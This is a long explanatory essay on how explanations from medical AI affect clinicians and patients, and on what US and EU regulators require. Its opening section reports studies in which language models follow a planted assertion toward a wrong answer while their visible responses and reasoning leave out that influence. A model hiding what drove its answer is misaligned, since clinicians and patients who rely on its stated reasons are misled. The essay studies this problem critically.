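On a ward, the equivalent of a hint is a mistaken diagnosis that staff copy from note to note until it looks like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 questions. One made a false clinical claim in favour of a wrong answer, and the other simply asserted that the wrong answer was right. On 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the model's visible response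 mentioned the misleading sentence.

| Model | Chose the wrong answer after a false claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the false claim | Response omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (small, open) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b (large, open) | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The assertion contained no evidence, yet it misled every model more often than the false claim did, and the responses mentioned it less often. Adding the assertion made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often when the sentence attributed it to an authority, but only four points more often when the sentence attributed it to the patient.

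A reader can't take a response that mentions no outside influence as reassurance, because it looks the same whether it leaves out the assertion or the false claim. The model had chosen the wrong answer in 61% to 88% of responses that omitted the assertion, but in only 2% to 15% of those that omitted the false claim, because most of the latter had ignored the claim.

The longer reasoning that a model writes before its response mentions the misleading sentence more often than the response does. The two open models omitted it from their reasoning in at most 19% of cases. But the companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full reasoning, so a hospital that buys access to one of these models usually sees only the response.

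A model's reasoning can pass on the influence of a misleading sentence without mentioning it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning texts of this kind from R1-14B, cut each off at various points, attached the partial text to the same question without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish. When the misleading sentence was a false claim, the partial text typically led to the wrong answer at least half the time once it was about a third complete. When the sentence was an assertion, this happened only once the text was about 72% complete. The study had no ordinary texts for comparison, so part of that delay may just reflect how late the model usually settles on an answer.

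Some weaknesses have faded. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which older models favoured an option because the right answer had always been in that position in the examples, but their explanations never mentioned this. Afolabi and colleagues tried the same pattern on the newer models, and it had almost no effect. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests for each version of a model, because an old failure or success may no longer apply.

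### How clinicians respond

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that showing people a model's reasoning encourages them to defer to its judgement. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the software seem like a thinking colleague. They don't believe that seeming human is enough, since people don't ask just any human to calculate a dose. In their account, it makes deference conceivable, and people then defer because they believe the software knows more. They want developers to stop having models give users reasons for their outputs.

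Their November 2026 paper is an argument, not an experiment, and it supports a weaker conclusion than that. In one study they cite, which predates today's chatbots, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on skin conditions, lay people were more likely than experienced physicians to follow wrong advice that came with explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically, but notes that none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

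A randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026 provides better evidence that wrong advice from a language model can mislead trained doctors. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by Veeva, trained doctors should have been able to identify these errors. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

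Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those in the flawed group scored 73.3% and were right in 76.1%. The flawed group received flawed suggestions in three cases and sound ones in the other three. If it did as well as the error-free group on the cases with sound suggestions, the 11.6-point gap in reasoning scores comes entirely from the other three, where the gap would be about 23 points.

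The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed suggestions left doctors worse off than no suggestions. Half of the cases contained errors, far more than a hospital should accept. The trial also did not vary whether a suggestion came with reasons, so it can't show that the reasons caused the harm. A direct test would give two groups the same wrong answers but show the reasons to only one.

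*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial of a remedy. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, and a rating of each suggestion, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both additions, either could explain the gain. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because it can differ between a right and a wrong suggestion, whereas a language model can write a confident rationale for both.

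The format of a conversational system's explanation seems to affect how doctors feel more than what they decide. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners each diagnose 40 lung cases with an AI assistant that gave wrong suggestions either rarely or more often. The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with highlighted passages.

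| Format | Correct diagnoses | Seconds per case, more reliable AI | Seconds per case, less reliable AI | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 79 | 107 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 99 | 113 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 85 | 91 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 87 | 96 | 4.17 |

The differences in accuracy between formats could be due to chance, but trust varied by more than a point. Highlighted text, the format most like an ordinary chatbot's answer, was the most trusted and the most popular. Trust fell from 4.66 with the more reliable assistant to 2.72 with the less reliable one, so these doctors noticed that something was wrong. They also took longer with it, perhaps because they were checking more. But they had only three diagnoses to choose from and were nearly always right, so no format could have helped much. Every doctor saw some explanation, so the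 experiment does not show what explanations added.

### Rationales as arguments that a doctor can check

Written rationales can still be useful. Xu and colleagues distinguish a decorative rationale, which does not drive the answer, from an unfaithful one, which misdescribes what drove it. They add that a decorative rationale may help a reader check the answer. Doctors treat each other's arguments in much the same way. A consultant who hears a junior doctor's case for sepsis checks the lactate and blood pressure, and doesn't need to know what first made the junior suspect it.

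How far this works depends on the claim. A rationale for the ward patient might contain the following.

| Claim | How a doctor can check it | What the check doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| "Lactate was 4.1 at 06:00" | Open the laboratory results | Whether the lactate influenced the answer |
| "The hospital guideline says to repeat the test" | Open the guideline | Whether the guideline fits this patient |
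| "High lactate with low blood pressure suggests sepsis" | Apply medical knowledge | Whether something else explains both |
| "I gave most weight to the lactate" | No check at the bedside; developers have to change the lactate and rerun the model | Whether the same holds for the next patient |

Every statement in a rationale can be true while the conclusion is wrong. For example, if a rationale leaves out the asthma drug that raised a patient's lactate, a doctor who checks each sentence will find no error. The doctor has to notice what is missing without any help from the text.

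A hidden hint causes a different problem, because the doctor may count one opinion twice. Suppose that 20% of patients like this one have sepsis, and that a colleague's note of "probable sepsis" is four times as likely for patients who have it as for patients who don't. The note raises the probability to 50%. A second, independent opinion of the same quality would raise it to 80%. If the model took its answer from the note and then wrote an argument for it, the probability should stay at 50%. A doctor who takes the rationale for a second opinion will act as if it were 80%, and checking the lactate would not reveal the mistake.

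Checking a model's stated reasoning can also lead someone to reject a correct answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the side of a triangle as 16 in one step and then uses the correct value, 13, in a later one. A doctor who found a similar slip in a dose calculation might reject a correct dose.

The larger problem is that readers may not check at all. The physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had training and ordinary reference materials, and should have been able to spot the errors, but they still did worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A rationale that links each value to the record and each recommendation to a page of the guideline should therefore be safer than one that makes the same claims in flowing prose, although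 none of these studies compared the two. Readers also need enough knowledge to judge what they read. Afolabi and colleagues collected the three models' answers to 30 questions from patients. Five physicians rated some models clearly above others, while ten lay people rated them all about equally well.

### What an evaluation should score

Evaluators start with the factual claims in the model's rationale, because those are the part a doctor can use. They can count how many cited values match the patient's record, how many cited guidelines exist and support the statement, and how many important findings against the answer the rationale leaves out. For the last count, clinicians need to list the relevant findings before they see the rationale, because fluent text might otherwise persuade them that nothing is missing.

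Fidelity needs its own score if anyone will use the rationale to understand how the model works, for example to find faults. The developers should edit findings, add hints like those in real records, such as an old diagnosis or a referral letter, and report how often the answer changed without the rationale mentioning why. They should also rerun unchanged cases to measure chance variation. Agreement with a second model is a poor substitute for these tests. In the experiment by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Some of that gap is probably due to wording, because repeated runs of a single model shared only 3% to 13% of them.

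Evaluators should test a rationale's usefulness in the same kind of trial with clinicians as any other explanation, and also record how often the clinicians opened the sources it cites. If a rationale does well on factual accuracy and in the trial but fails the hint test, a hospital can still use it, as long as the screen presents it as an argument for the answer and not as an account of how the software reached it.

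## Whether explanations help patients

Patients usually hear about the software through a clinician, so an explanation can fail with either of them.

Patients also want different things from an explanation than clinicians do. They may want to know that software played a part, to understand what it contributed, to share in the decision or to object to a mistake. Doctors may hope that an explanation persuades patients to follow good advice. Evaluations need a separate measure for each of these aims.

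| Aim | Possible measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that AI was used | Ask patients after the visit whether software contributed, and compare their answers with the record | Patients may remember the notice but not know what the software did |
| Understanding its contribution | Comprehension questions, or asking patients to repeat the point in their own words | Patients may repeat a sentence without being able to apply it |
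| Taking part in the decision | A scale of decisional conflict, or recordings of the conversation | Patients may feel sure of a choice that rests on a false belief |
| Questioning the decision | Rates of questions and appeals | Few appeals may mean contentment or ignorance |
| Acting on advice | Whether patients return for a test or take a medicine | Patients may follow wrong advice |

Comprehension questions are the easiest of these measures to arrange. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, researchers gave 54 participants AI-written explanations of medical notes and asked each participant 11 factual questions. Participants answered 583 of the 594 questions correctly (98.1%). So people can follow such texts, but a score that high leaves almost no room for a better version to show an improvement. The score would also be more informative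 alongside one from readers of the original notes. Participants rated the explanations 4.58 out of 5 for clarity and preferred them to the originals in 70% of comparisons.

Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty accessing or understanding health information (Ankolekar, 2026), so testing an explanation only on confident readers will overestimate how many patients understand it.

Researchers usually measure how patients experience taking part in decisions with the Decisional Conflict Scale, which Annette O'Connor published in 1995. Its 16 statements cover whether people feel informed, supported, clear about their values and sure of their choice. Each answer scores from 0 (no conflict) to 4, and researchers multiply the average by 25. For example, a patient who scores 1 on 12 statements and 3 on the other four has an average of 1.5 and a total of 37.5. People who score above 37.5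 tend to delay decisions or feel unsure about them. Because the scale measures feelings, a patient who believes a fluent but false explanation may still get an excellent (low) score.

Appeals are hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions were wrong. Suppose a hospital audits 1,000 decisions and finds mistakes in 50. Without explanations, patients appeal five of the mistakes and 20 of the sound decisions. With explanations, they appeal 15 mistakes and 60 sound decisions. The share of mistakes that patients catch rises from 10% to 30%, but the total number of appeals also triples, which might look like growing discontent. One appeal in five is justified in both cases, so staff spend three times as long on appeals to find three times as many mistakes.

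### What a ward patient's relative might be told

Suppose the ward patient with high lactate and low blood pressure is an elderly woman who takes an asthma drug, and her daughter asks why the nurses are suddenly checking on her so often. The attributions of 0.30 for lactate and 0.20 for blood pressure would tell the daughter nothing she could use. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a patient needs to know what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes the options. The clinician should also keep the software's estimate separate from their own recommendation. A doctor who followed this advice might tell the daughter:

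"A computer program estimated your mother's chance of getting worse at 60 in 100, mainly because a blood test result was high and her blood pressure was low. Her asthma medicine can also raise that result, and the program doesn't take medicines into account. I've examined her and can't rule out an infection, so I recommend starting antibiotics while we repeat the test. Has she stopped taking that medicine?"

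This short speech serves all five aims, but the doctor needs information that the ranked list does not contain. The doctor has to know that the program ignores medicines and that about 60 in 100 patients with this score actually get worse. If the developers never checked that figure, it is misleading however clearly the doctor states it.

The daughter could also be given a counterfactual, that the program's estimate would have been 30 in 100 if her mother's blood pressure had been normal. This is true of the model, but she might conclude that a drug to raise her mother's blood pressure would halve the danger. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, warn that many people want causal explanations, which explanation methods often cannot provide. A good comprehension question would therefore ask whether the program's answer shows that such a drug would help.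 The correct answer is no, and a daughter who answers yes has misunderstood what the program can show, even if she understood the sentence.

This makes a recent finding about counterfactuals hard to interpret. In the scenario study *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026), physicians and patient proxies (people who stand in for patients) both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. The difference supports testing patients' explanations separately from doctors', but it does not show that patients should get counterfactuals. People can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding it, and proxies might like counterfactuals partly because they sound like advice about what to change. Proxies also aren't ill and don't have to live with the decision.

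Researchers can't fill this gap with the questionnaires they use with clinicians. Patients can't answer questions about whether a heatmap matches their clinical judgement or whether they would use the system in clinical practice, both of which are among the items that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected. To study patients, researchers have to write new questions or borrow them from research on health communication.

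### Accuracy, explanations or a responsible doctor

Most research on patients concerns what the public would prefer. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) ran two five-day citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public who heard evidence and discussed it before voting. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, and chose one for each of four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, shortlisting job applicants and deciding which offenders to offer rehabilitation.

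The jurors favoured accuracy over explanations in the two medical situations, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in the other two. Those who favoured accuracy pointed to the consequences of decisions for individuals and society and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explanations thought they could help people learn and improve their prospects, and make it easier for humans to find and correct biases. This pattern makes sense, because a rejected job applicant can use the reasons to do better next time, while someone having a stroke can't use them in that way.

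The jurors deliberated for five days, so their opinions are better informed than most survey answers. But there were only 36 of them, and they were citizens imagining that they were ill. They also had to choose between accuracy and explanations, a choice that Rudin argues is often unnecessary.

A Danish survey from the same year seems to contradict the juries. For *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) invited a representative sample of 1,678 adults, and 1,027 took part. In this conjoint survey, people repeatedly chose between options that differed in several features, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much each feature mattered. A physician having final responsibility mattered most, with 46.8% of the total weight. Explainability had 27.3%, and testing the system for discrimination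 had 14.8%. The other three features, including accuracy, shared the remaining 11.1%.

These weights do not show that Danes care little about accuracy. Researchers calculate a feature's weight from the difference in appeal between its best and worst versions:

weight of a feature = its range of appeal / sum of the ranges for all features.

Suppose a full explanation adds 1.2 units of appeal compared with none, and each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.08. If a survey offers systems that are 80% or 85% accurate, the difference in accuracy is worth 0.4 units, so accuracy gets 0.4 / 1.6 = 25% of the weight between these two features. If the survey offers 60% or 95%, accuracy gets 2.8 / 4.0 = 70%, even though preferences are the same. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they appear to. The Danish result on responsibility is harder to dismiss, because participants in the Geneva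 workshops also put human review above explanations.

How comfortable Americans say they are with AI in health care depends heavily on how the poll question is worded. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% of adults would feel uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) puts the share who are comfortable with their doctor using AI at only one in four. But *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which over half of adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions, provided that a clinician could review and override them.

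All three results appeared within six weeks, so a sudden change of opinion is unlikely to explain the difference. Sampling is probably not the main cause either, at least for Pew, whose respondents belong to a nationally representative panel of randomly selected people, according to Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*. Pew described a provider who relied on AI, while Gallup described a clinician who could overrule it. Gallup's respondents were also more comfortable with AI than doctors were, as Thompson (2026) reports in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, so doctors may misjudge what their patients want.

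These polls show that people want a human in charge, but not that oversight matters more to them than an explanation, because none of them offered both. But a clinician who can override the software protects patients only if they notice when to do so, and many participants in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did not.

### What happens when patients know

Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that providers tell them about any use of AI in their care. Gleeson (2026), in *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, reports that 53% feel they have little or no control over that use. A notice could keep patients informed without giving them any more control. To give them some, a hospital would have to let them act on the information, for example by asking for a second reading.

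Telling patients that a physician used AI can also reduce their trust in the physician. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes two experiments in which potential patients read about a consultation. They trusted the resulting decision less when the AI had suggested a preliminary diagnosis to the physician than when it had supplied only extra analyses or visualisations. They also thought the physician was less trustworthy and less considerate of the patient's circumstances. In their comments, some worried that a wrong suggestion could bias the physician.

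Patients were right to worry that AI could mislead their doctors. Ankolekar cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions made radiologists more likely to misread mammograms, whatever their experience. Some loss of trust may therefore be appropriate, just as it is when clinicians learn that a model is unreliable. A hospital that judged its explanations by patients' trust would have a reason to say as little as possible about the software. A better measure is whether patients' trust rises with the accuracy of the software and the doctor, although patients can hardly judge that accuracy unless someone gives them the figures.

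The results come from people reading about an imaginary consultation. A patient in pain who has known the doctor for years might react more mildly or more strongly.

### Patients who bring their own explanation

Patients increasingly get explanations without a clinician, by describing their symptoms to a chatbot. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had done this. The interviewees said AI helped them judge how serious their illness was, prepare questions for the doctor and understand the doctor's reasoning afterwards.

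A survey of 546 other users was consistent with this account. People who rated the AI's explanations one point higher on a five-point scale also rated their own understanding of their illness 0.57 points higher. Each extra point of understanding was associated with 0.35 points more participation in consultations, giving an indirect association of 0.57 × 0.35 = 0.20. Ratings of the AI were also linked to trust in physicians, with an indirect association of 0.13 through understanding the diagnosis and 0.10 through seeing the AI's conclusion match the doctor's.

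These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Everyone answered all the questions at one sitting, so some people's tendency to give high ratings would be enough to produce positive associations. The AI session and the doctor's appointment didn't have to concern the same illness. Ding and Wang call people's grasp of their illness "calibrated", but they measured it by asking people how far they agreed with statements about themselves, and didn't compare the answers with a medical assessment. The survey suggests that chatbot users feel more prepared, but it doesn't show whether they are.

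A study in *Nature Medicine* gives a reason for caution about giving patients AI explanations. Nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the university department where the study's leader works, reports that the explanations swayed participants with more clinical training much less, but still had some effect on them. Patients, who have the least training, are the most susceptible. The article describes a patient who arrives convinced of a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor must both find the right one and change the patient's mind.

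For software that gives patients advice directly, evaluators should count how often patients follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, as they would for clinicians.

### Patients as reviewers of hospital software

Some hospitals ask patients to judge the software before anyone uses it in their care. *Patients Are Auditing Hospital AI Tools* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Stanford Health Care does this through its Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI. Patients there raise concerns that data scientists would not. They worry that automated summaries will miss personal details and that doctors will look at the screen instead of at them. A test of accuracy or fidelity would not reveal either problem.

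Yesil concludes that a tool that damages patients' trust will fail in practice, because alienated patients withhold information or ignore advice. This is plausible, but the Stanford panel's comments do not show it. To test it, a hospital would have to compare what patients disclose with and without the tool. Yesil also notes that gathering detailed feedback is slow and expensive and can't keep pace with software updates. A hospital could limit the burden by asking patients again only when an update changes what the software does for them or what staff tell them about it.

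These reviewers are well placed to judge whether the doctor's speech to the daughter sounds cold, whether "60 in 100" frightens people and whether a relative would dare to correct the medicine list. They can't judge whether lactate actually affected the model's output. Regular reviewers also learn the vocabulary, so they no longer resemble patients hearing about the software for the first time. A panel can therefore help write the notice and the comprehension questions, but the hospital should test both on people who have never seen them. Co-design workshops like those in Geneva have the same limitation.

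### Whether consent requires an explanation

Blackman and Veerapen think reliable software and a clinician who makes the final decision are enough for consent. Amann and colleagues think patients must also know which inputs the software weighs most heavily, so that they can compare its goals with their own.

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, takes a position between them. It starts from *Canterbury v. Spence*, an American case under which doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would consider material. Courts already treat a change of surgeon, a trainee's participation or a hospital's use of an outside service to read a scan as relevant to consent. The article argues that patients have the same interest in knowing when software has shaped a diagnosis. It proposes that doctors be required to tell patients when AI has contributed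 meaningfully to the judgement. The rule would not require a technical explanation or give patients a veto.

This is a modest demand, and it fits the 72% who want to know. It is hard to decide, though, when software becomes a meaningful participant. An early warning system calculates a risk for every patient on the ward every few hours. If every calculation counts, the notice will become a line on the admission form that nobody reads. If only calculations that change a patient's treatment count, staff have to work out which ones did. The law on notices and explanations varies between countries and is a separate matter from what helps patients.

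A trial could test part of this dispute. Researchers could randomly split patients facing a real decision into two groups. Both groups would learn that software contributed, how often it is right for patients like them, and which clinician is responsible. Only one group would also hear why the software gave its output in their case. Before the decision, researchers would ask patients what mattered most to them, such as living longer or avoiding discomfort, and afterwards check whether their choices matched. If the choices matched no more often in the group that heard the explanation, Amann and colleagues' argument about goals would be much weaker, and a plain statement of what the software aims to predict might serve patients better than a list of inputs.

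Nobody should plant errors in real patients' records, so the test of whether people can question a decision has to use role play. Former patients could take the daughter's part with a record that wrongly lists the asthma drug as stopped. Researchers would count how many spot the mistake with an explanation and without one. Suppose they expect the share to rise from 20% to 35%. With the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs

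7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 136 people.

Former patients are better stand-ins for current patients than healthy volunteers are, because they have experienced depending on decisions made on a ward. However, those decisions no longer affect their own care.

Those who favor reliability figures and an accountable clinician over explanations must show that patients understand the figures, including that software which is right for 80 in 100 patients overall may do worse for people like them. They must also show that the clinician catches a reasonable share of the software's errors. Ankolekar points out that a clinician who has already deferred to the algorithm may pass on its conclusion as if it were an independent assessment.

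Some people want patients to understand the decision even if understanding changes nothing, because they see it as part of respecting them. Trial results can't show that this view is wrong, but a hospital that holds it hasn't met its own standard if most patients can't say afterwards what the explanation meant.

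## What regulators ask for

A hospital can set its own standard for what clinicians and patients should understand, but laws and regulators set the minimum. Their documents often use "transparency" and "explainability" loosely, without separating three demands. The first is device information, which covers the software's purpose, training data, accuracy and known limits and is the same for every patient. The second is an output explanation, which gives the reasons for one result. The third is evidence of understanding, which comes from testing whether the intended users can interpret what the software shows them.

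For the ward patient, the fact that the program ignores medicines is device information, and the doctor needed it to speak honestly to the patient's daughter. The attributions of 0.30 and 0.20 are an output explanation. The share of nurses who can say what the risk would be after correcting for the slipped cuff is evidence of understanding. A vendor could show attributions on every screen without disclosing that the program ignores medicines or testing whether nurses understand the output.

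| Rule | What it requires | Who has to act, and when | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decision support test (2016) | A recommendation whose basis a clinician can review | Vendors that want to stay outside device regulation, before sale | Binding |
| FDA draft guidance (2025) | Device information and usability evaluation | Manufacturers, when they apply to sell a device | Recommendation only |
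| US health records rule (2024) | Device information | Makers of certified record systems, while clinicians use a predictive tool | Took effect in 2025; the government proposed removing it that December |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Device information and the means to interpret outputs | Vendors before sale, with related duties for hospitals in use | Law, but not yet applicable to medical devices |
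| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Output explanation on request | Hospitals, after a decision | Covers few medical uses |
| EU data protection law, as the Court of Justice reads it | Output explanation on request | Whoever controls the data behind an automated decision | Binding |
| UK device regulations (2002) | Nothing specific about explanations | Manufacturers, before and after sale | Binding |
| UK National Commission (2026) | Device information and attention to how people use the device | The regulator, manufacturers and hospitals | Recommendations that the government has accepted |

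### United States

In the United States, a good enough explanation can help exempt software from medical device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to health professionals, not patients, and must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Even a clear heatmap therefore can't exempt a chest X-ray model, but a tool that recommends treatments from a patient's record might qualify.

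The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. It advises vendors to describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language, and to show the patient information behind a recommendation. This combines device information with an explanation of the output. The statute does not require evidence that professionals understand this information, although the exemption is based on the assumption that a professional who can check the reasons will not rely on the advice. The trial in Pakistan gives reason to doubt this assumption, since the physicians there could check the written suggestions and still did worse when these contained errors.

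Software that still counts as a device needs a marketing submission, the file a manufacturer sends the FDA before selling it. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance dated 7 January 2025, describes what that file should contain for AI. It has chapters on the user interface, labelling, validation and monitoring after sale, and appendices on transparency, usability evaluation and an example model card, a short structured summary of how developers built and tested a model. It also recommends evidence on whether the device benefits patients of different races, sexes and ages similarly. The explainability card that four FDA scientists designed is research, and manufacturers don't have to fill one in.

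The draft is not legally binding, and a final version would not be either. The FDA notes that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, which the device centre works through as resources allow. The same list includes guidance on what human factors information to include in a submission, meaning evidence about how people use a device and where they make mistakes. That guidance may matter more for explanations, because a reviewer cannot tell from a model card whether a nurse can read the display.

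In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's device regulator published joint voluntary principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The principles cover who needs information, why, what it should contain, and where, when and how to give it. They define transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer whose model's logic can't be interpreted can therefore follow the principles without explaining any output.

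A different part of the US health department certifies electronic record systems. Under a rule that took effect in January 2025, makers of certified systems must give clinicians 31 pieces of information, in plain language, about each predictive tool they supply. These include the inputs, the uses the developer warns against, and how the developer tested the tool for accuracy and fairness. This is the most detailed US requirement for device information, but it doesn't cover vendors that sell their tools separately from the record system. In December 2025 the department proposed removing this requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation, so a hospital that relies on the 31 items would be wise to require them in its contracts.

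The rules for software built on language models are not yet settled. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August 2026 to collect comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to require some of these devices to show competence in the clinical tasks they perform. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA paper's plan to judge risk by both how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

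Neither axis measures explanations directly. Explanations could affect the first, since a device looks less independent if a clinician reviews its reasons, but it is only less independent if the review catches mistakes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers held accountable for these tools because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is partly an argument about explanations, because a vendor whose tool shows its reasons can claim that the doctor should have spotted the error. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice, so a settled rule is probably some way off.

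### European Union

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to support their claims with clinical evidence and to reduce the risk of mistakes in use, taking account of users' knowledge and training. It does not require them to explain an output, but a manufacturer whose heatmap misleads doctors could still break these general rules. The regulation also requires a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, to check most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

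That check also brings the software under the AI Act, which classes AI as high-risk if it is a product that needs such a certificate, or a safety component of one. Article 13 requires the vendor (the "provider") to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it properly. The vendor must supply instructions that cover accuracy, limits and, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its output, so a system without explanations can still comply. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

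The duties to support interpretation and to guard against over-reliance can conflict. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions interpretation tools as one way to help people read an output, but several experiments with clinicians suggest that such tools can make wrong advice more persuasive. An explanation that a vendor adds to help with interpretation could therefore worsen over-reliance, and the act does not require a trial that would reveal this. The European standards bodies are writing detailed standards for Articles 9 to 15, which could still include a test with users.

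In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) applied the act to a real tool still in development. The tool predicts, among other things, how much longer each intensive-care patient will need to stay, so that coordinators can decide whom to move when the unit is full. The team included a former appeals court judge and engineers from the company building the tool. They found that the act mainly regulates the relationship between provider and deployer. It treats the coordinator who reads the prediction mostly as a person the hospital must train and authorise to oversee the system, and it does not require the design to start from the coordinator's needs. Hummel and colleagues think explanation methods can help meet the duties on transparency and oversight, but that no method can meet them alone. The analysis is careful, although two of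 its five authors work for the tool's developer and all five have a professional interest in explanations being useful.

None of these duties yet applies to an ordinary diagnostic device. The act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Under its original timetable, the duties apply from 2 August 2026 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A separate proposal in December 2025 would treat medical devices like cars and aircraft, to which the act applies only through later changes to their own rules. If legislators adopt it, Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to medical devices.

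Article 86 gives people who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's part in it and the main elements of the decision. This resembles what many patients want, but the right covers only decisions that rely on the uses listed in Annex III, which do not include diagnosis or treatment. Annex III does list a few medical uses, including triage of emergency patients, decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare, and risk assessment for life and health insurance.

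The ward patient's daughter therefore has no claim under Article 86, but a patient whom an emergency department's software placed at the back of the queue does. That patient still has no right to a list of attributions. The hospital could probably comply by explaining that the software suggested a low priority, that a nurse confirmed it, and that the main reasons were normal breathing and a normal pulse. Article 26 requires a hospital to tell people that it used a high-risk system on them, but only for the same list of uses.

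Data protection law sometimes gives patients more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the assessment worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

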